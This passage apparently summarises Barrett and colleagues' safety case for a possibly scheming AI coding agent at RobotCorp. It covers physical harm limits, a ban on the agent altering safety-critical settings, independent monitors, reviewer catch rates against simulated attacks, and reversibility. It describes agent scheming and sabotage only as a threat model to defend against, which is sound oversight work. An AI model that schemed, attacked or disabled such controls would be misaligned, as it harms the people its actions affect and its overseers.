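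Limits on harm are therefore usually the best replacement for uncertain oversight. Barrett and colleagues propose physical limits on RobotCorp's robots that no software can override, a ban on the agent changing safety-critical settings, and monitoring equipment that doesn't depend on the agent's code. In the earlier example, reviewers had to stop 97.5% of attacks. If the physical limits independently prevented 90% of the injuries and losses from attacks that reviewers missed, reviewers would need to stop only 75%. That is still demanding, but stopping all 11 attacks in a representative test would support it, whereas the 97.5% rate required stopping all 119.

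Reversibility helps most with failures that somebody is likely to notice soon. RobotCorp would respond to confirmed scheming by suspending the agent and withdrawing all the code it had contributed since the last verified version. Faulty code would remain in use until someone reported the problem, and Barrett and colleagues list code in products already shipped as a separate challenge. An injury can't be undone. A company should therefore test whether it can reverse an action, and how long that takes, before relying on reversibility.

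Restricting how an agent is used works only if the restriction is enforced. RobotCorp's plan keeps the agent away from the safety case and the review process, but so far only by policy, so a forbidden use might go unnoticed. Removing the agent's access would be a stronger safeguard.

A company can also wait for the evidence before it deploys an agent. Barrett and colleagues changed the decision facing RobotCorp's managers because the evidence did not exist yet. The managers would instead decide whether to pay for the controls and tests, and they would not deploy the agent based on the unfinished case.
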